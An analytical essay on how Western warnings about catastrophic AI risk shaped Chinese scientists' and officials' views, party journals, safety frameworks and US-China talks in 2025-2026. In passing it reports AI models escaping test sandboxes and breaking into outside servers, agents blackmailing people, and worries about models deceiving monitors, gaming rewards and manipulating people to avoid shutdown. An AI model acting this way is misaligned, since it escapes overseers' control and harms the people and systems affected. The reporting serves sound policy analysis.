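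They complained that Chinese researchers and companies cared more about developing AI than about making AGI safe. But they also called for China to train AGI specialists urgently, and thought humanity should design a "controlled intelligence explosion". They accepted Bostrom's account of the danger and concluded that AGI needed care, but they didn't conclude that China should do without it. The paper doesn't show what Gao told the Politburo three years earlier. In 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility.

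One of his co-authors, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, had been interested in the subject for longer. In 2015 Huang wrote that nothing fundamental prevented a "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human brain and improve itself. He was mostly hopeful, though he admitted that nobody knew whether it would bring angels or devils. By 2021 he was writing about the dangers, and in 2023 he signed the pause letter. Huang therefore seems to have believed such machines could be powerful before he took up the warnings, the reverse of the order the alerting argument describes. However, he may have read Bostrom by 2015.

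Other concerns had Chinese roots. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua University, worried about control because neural networks have technical flaws. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while the robots were still rudimentary. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, whose essay Ding translated and introduced in *The Bostrom of China?*, regarded superintelligence as an existential risk and proposed a political remedy based on his own theory of *tianxia*, or "all-under-heaven". Zeng Yi's slides for *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* also draw on a Chinese philosopher, Wang Yangming, for ideas about how a machine might acquire a moral sense.

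So Chinese thinkers could worry about uncontrollable machines without Western influence. But the detailed argument that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity seems to have come largely from abroad, at least in Gao's paper.

### The dialogues and who signed

In October 2023 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety near Oxford. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and taught in the United States for much of his career. The participants warned that uncontrolled AI development could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

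The second meeting took place in Beijing in March 2024. Hinton, Bengio and Yao were among those who signed a statement that AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", as Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported. The signatories recommended red lines that developers should not cross. The head of Zhipu AI, one of China's leading model developers, also signed. Two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the voluntary safety commitments that AI developers made at a summit in Seoul.

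Ideas travelled in both directions. In July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a paper that called AI safety a global public good. Its lead drafter, Xue Lan, signed two of the first three statements. The scientists used the same phrase at the third dialogue, in Venice that September, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). Economists have long used the term, so the match may be a coincidence.

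The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in 2025, again called for red lines. By the fifth, in London in April 2026, the scientists had turned mainly to attacks by terrorists and other small groups. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces their statement, which mentions loss of control only briefly, as a later danger. Washington and Beijing can more easily agree to stop terrorists than to limit themselves. But the scientists also warned that AI could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system, which might make a defence ministry want that capability for itself.

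Some advocates met officials directly. On 24 July 2025 Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city's development and talked about building a governance framework. Two days later Hinton told the World AI Conference that AI agents would seek more control and could manipulate the people trying to switch them off, according to Yicai's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. This is unusually good evidence that a prominent Western advocate met a Chinese leader in person. But Chen was encouraging AI development in Shanghai anyway, and there is no sign that Hinton changed Chen's mind in either direction.

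### A safety institute without a laboratory

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the Chinese institution most clearly based on a Western model. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins from the Chinese signatures on the 2023 extinction statement to the Bletchley Park summit that November. Britain invited China to the summit, where the British and American governments announced their own AI safety institutes. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, after Tegmark brought up such institutes, several Chinese panellists said they would like one too.

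The association launched in February 2025, alongside an AI summit in Paris. Yao, Xue and Zeng were among its leading figures, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, promoted it. In its launch document, the association proposed warning thresholds for AI that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". France and India had announced their own institutes the month before without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. So the Chinese founders kept a concern that some other governments were dropping.

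They had little power to act on it. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA, while Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA does not test models itself, though some of its member organisations do. Its website was only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think its leading experts are sincerely worried, but that the government backed it mainly to secure a place in international discussions.

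Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, also signed a domestic version of the Seoul commitments. These too are voluntary.

### From experts' norms to Xi's speech

In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry, chaired by Xue, called for people to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words in October 2023. Weeks later, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI.

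The phrase is hard to trace to the West. The State Council already wanted "controllable" AI in 2017, and the army's newspaper insisted on human command in 2018. Sheehan thinks the older official slogans were mainly about national security and sovereign control, so the words may have taken on a new meaning as the scientists' fears spread.

In July 2024 the Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety, and listed it beside biosafety and disaster prevention. Sheehan infers that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, not chatbots' political opinions. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024) claimed that Xi had put AI risk "front and centre" at the meeting, but one clause is weak evidence for that. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms. Brakel, who works for the organisation behind the pause letter, also cited a letter in which Xi praised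 Yao, but the praise was for Yao's scientific work.

The most detailed official texts come from TC260, a standards committee under the internet regulator. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was meant to carry out Xi's initiative. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and a third version in September 2026. Version 2.0 puts human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI and suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

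Version 2.0 is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer take it seriously, partly because the first version quickly led to technical standards and partly because the regulator released the second at a domestic cybersecurity event. However, it covers nearly thirty risks, and the main motive for China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content.

Other official work shows the same gap. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that lawmakers added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law without creating any new legal requirements. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry added deception and loss of control to its safety tests.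 Testing takes more resources than a speech, but companies don't have to delay models that fail.

That month *China Daily* printed excerpts from an interview in which Zeng told Peng Fei, a commentator for *People's Daily*, that it was better to "slow down a bit" than to rush into an irreversible danger. An editor's note in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) connects the interview with an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. More than 800 people had backed the letter in October 2025, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*. A Western warning therefore helped to prompt the interview, although Zeng had already told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. The newspaper added that the views were not necessarily its own, so the interview shows that editors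 were willing to print a call to slow down but doesn't show that the party had adopted one.

The most authoritative statement came from Xi at the World AI Conference in July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), he asked the world to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to keep AI under human control. Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist, said in DigiChina's forum on the speech that this was his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She thought he did not necessarily mean machines with harmful goals, because an essay in the party's leading theory journal a day earlier had suggested a broader worry about preserving human judgement and power.

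### Is it only talk?

A country that is behind loses little by calling for restraint, and it may even gain if the leader slows down. That would explain why Chinese officials endorsed safety principles when their companies could not yet build the most dangerous systems. But if that were the reason, such talk should fade as China catches up. In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group wrote instead that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern when Chinese models lagged, and paid it more attention as those models approached the frontier.

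Lu's observation does not prove that the concern is sincere. As she pointed out, China also needs credibility with foreign customers and governments as its models spread. Xi could have given much the same speech without being worried, since he used it to celebrate a new China-based organisation for AI cooperation and to offer training to developing countries.

How much the speech should change an observer's mind depends on how much more likely a worried government would be to make it than an unworried one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing seriously fears losing control. If a worried government would make such a speech 90 per cent of the time and an unworried one 60 per cent, hearing it raises the estimate to only about 39 per cent. A rule forcing Chinese companies to delay their best models would be much stronger evidence.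 If a worried government had a 30 per cent chance of imposing one and an unworried government 3 per cent, the rule would raise the estimate from 30 to about 81 per cent. Lu described Beijing's requirements for foundation models in July 2026 as modest.

Even a binding rule might not last. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Chinese regulators lack independence and follow changes in the political mood. It cites the last-minute halt to the financial company Ant Group's share sale in 2020, after its founder criticised regulators. The same lack of independence would also let a frightened leadership stop a training run quickly.

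Diplomacy is a weaker explanation for what Chinese scientists say at home. Logogram points out that many of their warnings are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms or in speeches to Chinese audiences, and that nobody promoted them abroad. Some scientists may want to look farsighted, and Zhang Bo has a commercial interest in safety as chief scientist of an AI security company. But Zhou Bowen, who runs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, has backed his calls for more safety work with one of the country's largest safety research programmes. Huang's institute has produced little safety research, despite his warnings.

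The party also has its own reason to be sincere in its caution. As Sheehan and Singer note, AI that escaped human control would escape the party's control too. The government already worries a great deal about what chatbots might say, so it should find it easy to worry about what a more capable system might do. Western warnings may have drawn Beijing's attention to this risk, but the party already valued control.

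### Fear of AGI is also belief in it

Caution does not necessarily slow development. Chinese officials often use the slogan that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and Xi wants AI to advance with "both speed and stability". Safety research can speed development, because companies will not trust important work to a system they cannot control. Brakel cited a report that science minister Yin Hejun and Zhu Songchun, head of Beijing's general AI institute, opposed restraint, so the cautious scientists also had opponents close to power.

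Concern about extinction counts for the alerting argument as well as against it, because fear of AGI depends on believing in its power as much as ambition does. At the 2024 conference in Shanghai, Yao said that people had found a way to create a species many times more powerful than themselves, and would be "eliminated" if they did nothing. Huang said that one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp, which suggests how fear and ambition can coexist.

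Zeng, by contrast, feared only superintelligence, which he thought might develop a will of its own. In his interview he described AGI as an information-processing tool with "broad application prospects". A government that followed him could pursue AGI at full speed and oppose only superintelligence. That policy would be workable if the two were far apart, but Gao's paper had warned that an AGI able to improve itself might become a superintelligence.

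## Beijing's answer to the 2026 calls for a slowdown

In the summer and autumn of 2026, many people inside the leading American AI laboratories asked for a slowdown, although they had a lot to lose from one. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly backed him, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026).

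Officials in Beijing had more reason to believe these warnings than any earlier ones, because they came from company heads, who know what their unreleased systems can do. If warnings lead rival governments to want AGI, this was a likely time for that to happen.

But the warnings came with other messages. Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could while keeping American firms' lead over China. The day after his call, President Trump blamed "negative forces" for the talk of danger and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Chen Qingrui (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, also listed demonstrations of AI's abilities for readers of the state-run Global Times. OpenAI had announced on 1 September that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed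 that, in four incidents during tests, its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computer systems.

### The warnings in the Chinese press

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay about "alien minds" on 6 September. Four days later the news site Guancha ran a long account of it, *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm"). It reported that no laboratory had worked out how to monitor such systems and keep their goals in line with people's, and that progress had come more from increasing computing power than from new theories of the mind. The second point is closer to advice on building such systems than to a warning, but Chinese engineers already knew it, and Beijing's city government had put computing power first in its 2023 measures.

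The same day, Guangming Online, the website of a party newspaper, carried a Global Times report on three Anthropic researchers who feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. David Cowhig translated the report in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). Duff had found little official coverage of the essays published up to January 2026, but by September party and state outlets were reporting warnings of extinction.

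### What Beijing called fear-mongering

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave the official reply on 14 September, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the governance of AI and serve nobody's interest. Semafor's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) treated the reply as a dismissal of the slowdown. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) that Beijing had dismissed some of the AI warnings as fearmongering and saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

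Guo seems to have been objecting to Americans frightening one another about China, not taking a position on whether AI might escape control. The Global Times presented his words as an answer to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security, and its headline complained of "fearmongering over China". Xi had also raised loss of control himself two months earlier, which makes it less likely that Guo was dismissing that risk.

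The Global Times also quoted experts who thought the proposed slowdown was a ploy. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, said that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing technological advantages. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, said Chinese progress "will not be constrained by the US". But Xin was at least as critical of Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson, because he thought their fixation on China was pushing safety aside. So the newspaper criticized Washington for taking safety too lightly and Amodei for using it as a weapon.

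Amodei's condition made the suspicion reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American firms are six months ahead and slow down until their lead is one month. If China then slows down by three months, the Americans can spend three more months on safety and still be one month ahead. Chinese restraint would make the American programme safer, which benefits everyone, but however long China slowed down, the Americans would still get there first. An official in Beijing could therefore believe everything Amodei said about the danger and still think his proposal a bad deal.

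Opinion outside the government was milder. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) found that Chinese technology and policy circles responded to the calls with scepticism rather than rejection, much as Americans did.

The official reply may have mattered most in Washington. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and since China won't, America can't. Guo's statement gave people who make this argument something to quote, even if he was objecting only to the talk of rivalry.

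### The minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was the most senior official to write about the dangers of AI that week. His ministry handles intelligence and counter-espionage. On 13 September he published an essay on six main risks in a government outlet. According to Thorbecke's column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), he worried most that deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare" would ruin social stability. Cyberthreats came second, and he did not mention human extinction. Semafor reported that his list included a threat to the security of the political regime.

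Chen also named two American products, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, that he thought could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. He wanted China to strengthen AI security in all areas.

The essay came out a day after Amodei's call, so Chen almost certainly wrote it without having read Amodei. He could have discussed the Anthropic researchers' warnings, which the Chinese press had already covered, but he wrote about hacking tools and social order. Chen was reacting to what American products could do, as officials had with AlphaGo and ChatGPT.

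Chen's essay also suggests how alarm could lead to ambition. A security service that fears a foreign hacking tool often wants one of its own, though Chen would not have said so in print. But that desire would come from the tool itself and would not require a belief that a machine might end humanity or decide who rules the world.

His emphasis on the regime fits Louis Puel's argument in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's great fear of AI", 2026) that China's race for AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the party's control. A minister with that priority might fear runaway AI, but he would consider other threats more urgent.

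### Plans made before the warnings

Chinese regulators had already planned for some of the risks the Americans were warning about. Reuters traced the idea that AI could escape human control through the safety frameworks issued under China's internet regulator. The 2024 version said it could not rule out an AI that obtained resources by itself, copied itself and competed with people for control. The 2025 version added that AI's intelligence might leap suddenly and unexpectedly. An expert later wrote in a commentary on the regulator's website that the new principle of "preventing loss of control" was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

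The most practical step came in May 2026, when the regulator and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper actions, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. In August a Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

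Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, although its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. Chinese models also pose risks. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

### One sentence in *Qiushi*

On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The author signed as Qing Yuan and gave no post or institution, which suggests a pen name. Qing Yuan lists deepfakes of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons among the risks that cross borders. Qing Yuan finds it "even more alarming" that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and writes that during an "intelligence explosion"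 (智能爆发) AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, which might even lead to major risks that "threaten human survival".

The translation dispute is over the word *baofa*. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post about the article, jacquesthibs (2026) translates the phrase as "intelligence explosion", the technical term for runaway self-improvement, but notes that some Chinese readers take it as the looser "intelligence burst". *Baofa* is the ordinary word for an eruption or outbreak, and a writer could use it for any sudden boom in AI. The usual Chinese term for an intelligence explosion is *zhineng baozha* (智能爆炸), which uses the word for a bomb going off.

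The rest of the article supports the stronger translation. In the preceding paragraph, Qing Yuan says that AI can improve itself and that advanced agents show signs of continuous "self-evolution" that existing tests cannot predict. Even a reader who took *baofa* to mean only a boom would have read about machines that keep improving themselves and might threaten human survival.

According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Chinese scientists had been saying similar things for years, and the regulator's website had already linked loss of control to human survival, but this publication ranked higher.

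Party journals had taken a different tone five months earlier. In June, *Hongqi Wengao* (红旗文稿) published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?"), a set of three essays. In one, Yang Jianlei argued that AI is a tool without a will of its own, and that panic about machines replacing people could lead to "strategic misjudgement". He wrote that China should seize its opportunity and that foreign pressure would help it innovate.

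American AI systems seem to have done more than American arguments to change Beijing's tone between June and November. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped their isolated environment during a test of hacking skill and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 24 July *Qiushi*'s website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026) ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), signed Zhong Yan. Zhong explains the incident with Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the Earth into paper clips. The article also cites Musk's warnings and Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely.

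Zhong's article is a clear case of Western warnings about catastrophic AI risk appearing in a central party outlet. The incident made the subject urgent, and Zhong used the warnings to explain it. Zhong called for care and did not mention dominance, arguing that countries must by no means refuse to develop AI but should govern it faster. Zhong also blamed the incident on America's market-led policy, which made the warnings useful to Beijing as well as frightening.

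The *Qiushi* article of November does not amount to a change of policy. Its author, Qing Yuan, proposes better technology for spotting risks, "red lines" and help for developing countries, but no pause or limit on training. Qing Yuan wants governments to build trust on easy subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief before they tackle hard ones, but sets no date for the hard ones. The danger the article calls most alarming would therefore be among the last that governments dealt with. Some readers may see the article as the journal's own view, jacquesthibs adds.

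The article also came out three days before Xi met Trump, so the editors may have wanted Americans to notice it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because on 27 November *Qiushi*'s website ran an extract for Chinese readers that kept the sentence about human survival, which the editors evidently did not regard as a slip.

### What Xi and Trump agreed

The two presidents had already discussed AI in Washington in September. They agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, and the White House said they would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry said it "attaches importance" to the new term (CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026).

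Trump was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so this polite answer is not evidence that Beijing expects superintelligence. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term and gave regulators 60 days to define it. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports the scholar Jiang Yuhao's argument that a new name would not solve AI's economic problems, and that huge spending on AI had so far raised productivity mainly within the technology sector. Talk of superintelligence is unlikely to alarm or tempt readers who share this view.

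Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. The leaders discussed superintelligence but not its definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). China's own record adds little detail. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two countries intend to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between them.

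Beijing gave up nothing by making the promise about military decisions, because the Chinese army's newspaper had insisted on human command since 2018. A wider agreement looked unlikely. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to work together on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Washington had also tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quoted analysts who thought the new limits would test the goodwill between the two governments.

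The safety channel and the guardrails are small achievements, but neither would have been possible if no one had talked about catastrophic risk. The export limits would have reminded Beijing of the rivalry no matter what the two men said about safety.

### A reason to race, a reason for care, or a trick

A government can take a warning about AGI as a reason to race, a reason for care or a rival's trick. The alerting argument predicts the first response, in which the government accepts that AGI is powerful but ignores the danger. A government that responds with care accepts both the power and the danger, while one that suspects a trick looks at who is speaking and what they gain. This suspicion predates 2026, as some Zhihu users thought *AI 2027* was an attempt to lobby for American policy.

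A government can suspect the motives behind a warning and still believe the warning. The Global Times accused the Americans of using safety to protect their lead, but also wrote in the headline that no winner could escape the risks. Suspicion still makes the warning a weaker reason to hold back, and it may push a government to go faster, since a rival who wants you to stop presumably thinks you are gaining.

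The longer Chinese texts most often urge care. On 5 November, Guangming Daily printed *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (2026) ("What kind of AGI do we need?") by Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a centre under the industry ministry. He puts "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term and is clearly not writing about chatbots. In his view, people who chase benchmark records and people who call for a pause both make the mistake of arguing about how capable AI should become and how fast. He says they should first ask whether anyone could observe, trace and constrain such a system once it was in use in society.

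Fan also rejects building AGI first and adding safeguards afterwards. He argues that models may behave deceptively when they know about their training or monitoring, and that a habit of exploiting flaws in how they are rewarded could spread into exploiting the supervision itself. He therefore wants safety to be part of the system, like the load-bearing structure of a building. AI safety researchers have the same worries, though he names none of them. If officials took his condition seriously, it would delay AGI without anyone calling for a slowdown.

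Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, proposed four limits on AI at a conference on 20 November, according to Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026) ("How should we set boundaries for agents?"). He would let AI plan, improve itself, and use resources and tools, but not rewrite its ultimate goals, approve its own evolution, or keep expanding its resources or its permissions. He cited the escape of OpenAI's agents and experiments in which AI agents had blackmailed people, and argued that an AI does not need to be conscious to be dangerous.

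Fang's second limit would still allow AI to design its successors, as long as a person approves. Some Chinese companies already want to do something like this. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, whose head signed the scientists' red lines in 2024, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

Zhou Li's article of 23 September, *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026) ("From technological change to global governance"), comes closest to supporting the race reading. Zhou writes that the major countries see AI as the commanding heights of future development, and that the gap between China and the United States keeps narrowing. His evidence is benchmark scores, data centres and electricity prices. He also calls for fairer global governance, but he does not cite the American warnings as a reason to hurry.

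| Text | Date in 2026 | Main reading |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong Yan, on *Qiushi*'s website | 24 July | Care, with blame for Washington |
| Chen Yixin's essay | 13 September | Care, mostly about social order and hacking |
| Foreign Ministry reply | 14 September | Hostile rhetoric |
| Experts in the Global Times | 14 September | Trick |
| Zhou Li | 23 September | Race, but not because of the warnings |
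| Fan Yaolin | 5 November | Care |
| Qing Yuan, in *Qiushi* | 16 November | Care |
| Fang Binxing | 20 November | Care |

None of these writers argues that Americans' fear of AGI means China must build it first. Public texts would probably understate such a conclusion, since a government that reached it would benefit from keeping quiet and editors prefer articles that make China look responsible. But Chinese writers openly call AI a strategic prize, so if the warnings had alerted them to AGI's strategic value, at least one would probably have cited them as a reason to build it.

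### No new money so far

Spending would be better evidence than articles, but no new Chinese fund, laboratory or state programme for AGI that responds to the calls has come to light since September. The agent guidelines and Sun Xiaobo's promise of legislation came earlier and concern safety.

Three months is a short time to wait, though. Beijing's city government responded to ChatGPT with a promise of support in less than three months, but the State Council published its national plan sixteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. If a national response to Amodei's call took sixteen months, it would arrive in January 2028. A change of priorities could appear earlier, at the party's annual economic conference, usually held in December, or in the premier's work report in March.

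## Whether China's government is racing to build AGI

Some analysts think Beijing has been moving towards AGI since 2017, so it might have been racing to build it long before the American calls for a slowdown. If they are wrong and Beijing is not racing, Western warnings cannot have caused a race, though they might still have made Beijing more interested in AGI.

People who argue about whether China is racing to build AGI often mean different things. Some mean that Chinese companies are trying to build it, and others that the Chinese state supports advanced AI. The alerting argument depends on a stronger claim, that the state is racing to AGI because it expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The first two claims could be true without the third, since a company may want AGI for profit and a government may subsidise powerful models to improve manufacturing.

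### What Chinese companies want

Chinese companies other than DeepSeek are also pursuing AGI. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), on his plan for reaching AGI. He would build a "brain" that understands language and images, give it hands and feet, and feed the results of its actions back to it so that it keeps modifying itself.

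In autumn 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described AGI as a certainty and said AI would go on to become a superintelligence that could improve itself. But his reason for wanting AGI was commercial. He argued that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so a machine able to do most of what people do would create the largest industry in the world.

Other executives were less keen on AGI. Robin Li of Baidu said the most powerful AI was still far from AGI, and Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI had pulled back from building foundation models by early 2025. Chinese executives seldom predict AGI as early as American executives do.

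These companies have ties to the state. Several state-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025, and the founder of MiniMax, another AI developer, met Premier Li Qiang in early 2026. But the premier meets many technology companies every year, and neither the investments nor the meeting shows that officials share the founders' goal.

### The case that the state is racing

Johnson made the fullest case for a state drive towards AGI in a 2025 Jamestown Foundation article. Johnson argues that Beijing can pursue frontier research and spread AI through the economy at the same time, because each supports the other. Wide use of AI brings growth and keeps the party legitimate, while breakthroughs give China its own general intelligence instead of one it must get from abroad. The state builds computing centres, runs competitions and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba turn the results into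 products. Johnson therefore considers it a misunderstanding of this system to read the emphasis on applications as indifference to AGI.

Much of Johnson's evidence comes from below the national leadership. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a competition for applications of general AI that drew more than 120 companies, and Anhui province held another with over 300 teams. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai issued a programme that divided the field into five branches, including AI in physical bodies and AI modelled on the brain. All of these used the ambiguous term *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The competitions suggest the weaker meaning, since the entrants surely had not built machines that could match people at nearly everything.

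A 2026 article in The Wire China starts instead with what Chinese laboratories have achieved. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 shocked people who thought those laboratories had fallen far behind or were not aiming for the frontier. The article attributes this misconception to analysts who saw Beijing using AI for economic growth and concluded that China was "not AGI-pilled", slang for not convinced that AGI is coming soon.

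Strong models show that Chinese laboratories care about the frontier, but they are weaker evidence about the government. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said in January 2026, some months before Kimi K3, that the company had matched leading models with 1 per cent of the resources of comparable laboratories. Even if she exaggerated, a company in a state crash programme would probably not describe itself that way.

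Neither article supplies the strategic motive. Johnson calls AGI a lever of international power, but also says China's pursuit of it is not a "quixotic moonshot", and doesn't argue that Beijing expects the first country to get AGI to dominate the rest. One of Johnson's translations could mislead readers on this point, because it has Xi urging the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity". The Chinese phrase, *zhanling xianji* (占领先机), means roughly to get in early, and contains no word for "decisive". Elsewhere Johnson translates the same phrase as "gaining the upper hand".

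An older paper, CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research*, comes closer to identifying the motive for a race to AGI. It connects the 2017 plan's aim of a "first mover advantage" with the idea that AI could design better versions of itself, so the leader's margin would keep growing. This is close to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. However, CSET inferred the connection from the plan's aim, and the State Council did not state it.

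The best evidence from someone with access to the leadership comes from Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. In February 2025 he wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was passing from "weak" to "strong", and called it a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". *Strong AI* is an old term for machines with general, humanlike intelligence. Gao therefore discussed something like AGI and great-power rivalry in the same article, though he had called AGI a distant possibility a year earlier.

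### The case that it isn't

After its staged debate in 2025, ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, and found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reached the same conclusion that year in The Wire China. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They argued that American companies were racing one another and using China as the justification. Ó hÉigeartaigh has criticised the language of AI races since 2018, so his conclusion is unsurprising, but he and Loke are right that China's top leaders have never made AGI a national target.

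The most useful version of the case that China's government isn't racing explains why officials would hold back when Chinese entrepreneurs do not. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) suggests that many people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI, and that officials see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. They also don't expect the first country to reach AGI to keep its lead. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a conference in Beijing that once someone has shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, giving electric cars as an example.

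If officials agree with Yao, they have little reason to race, because they can let the Americans pay for the expensive experiments and follow a few months later. The payoffs in the race game from the first section would then be wrong for China, because a country that holds back while its rival races would not get 0. The American strategist Alvin Graylin makes a related point to his own government in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, questioning the belief that the first country across a single finish line wins a permanent advantage.

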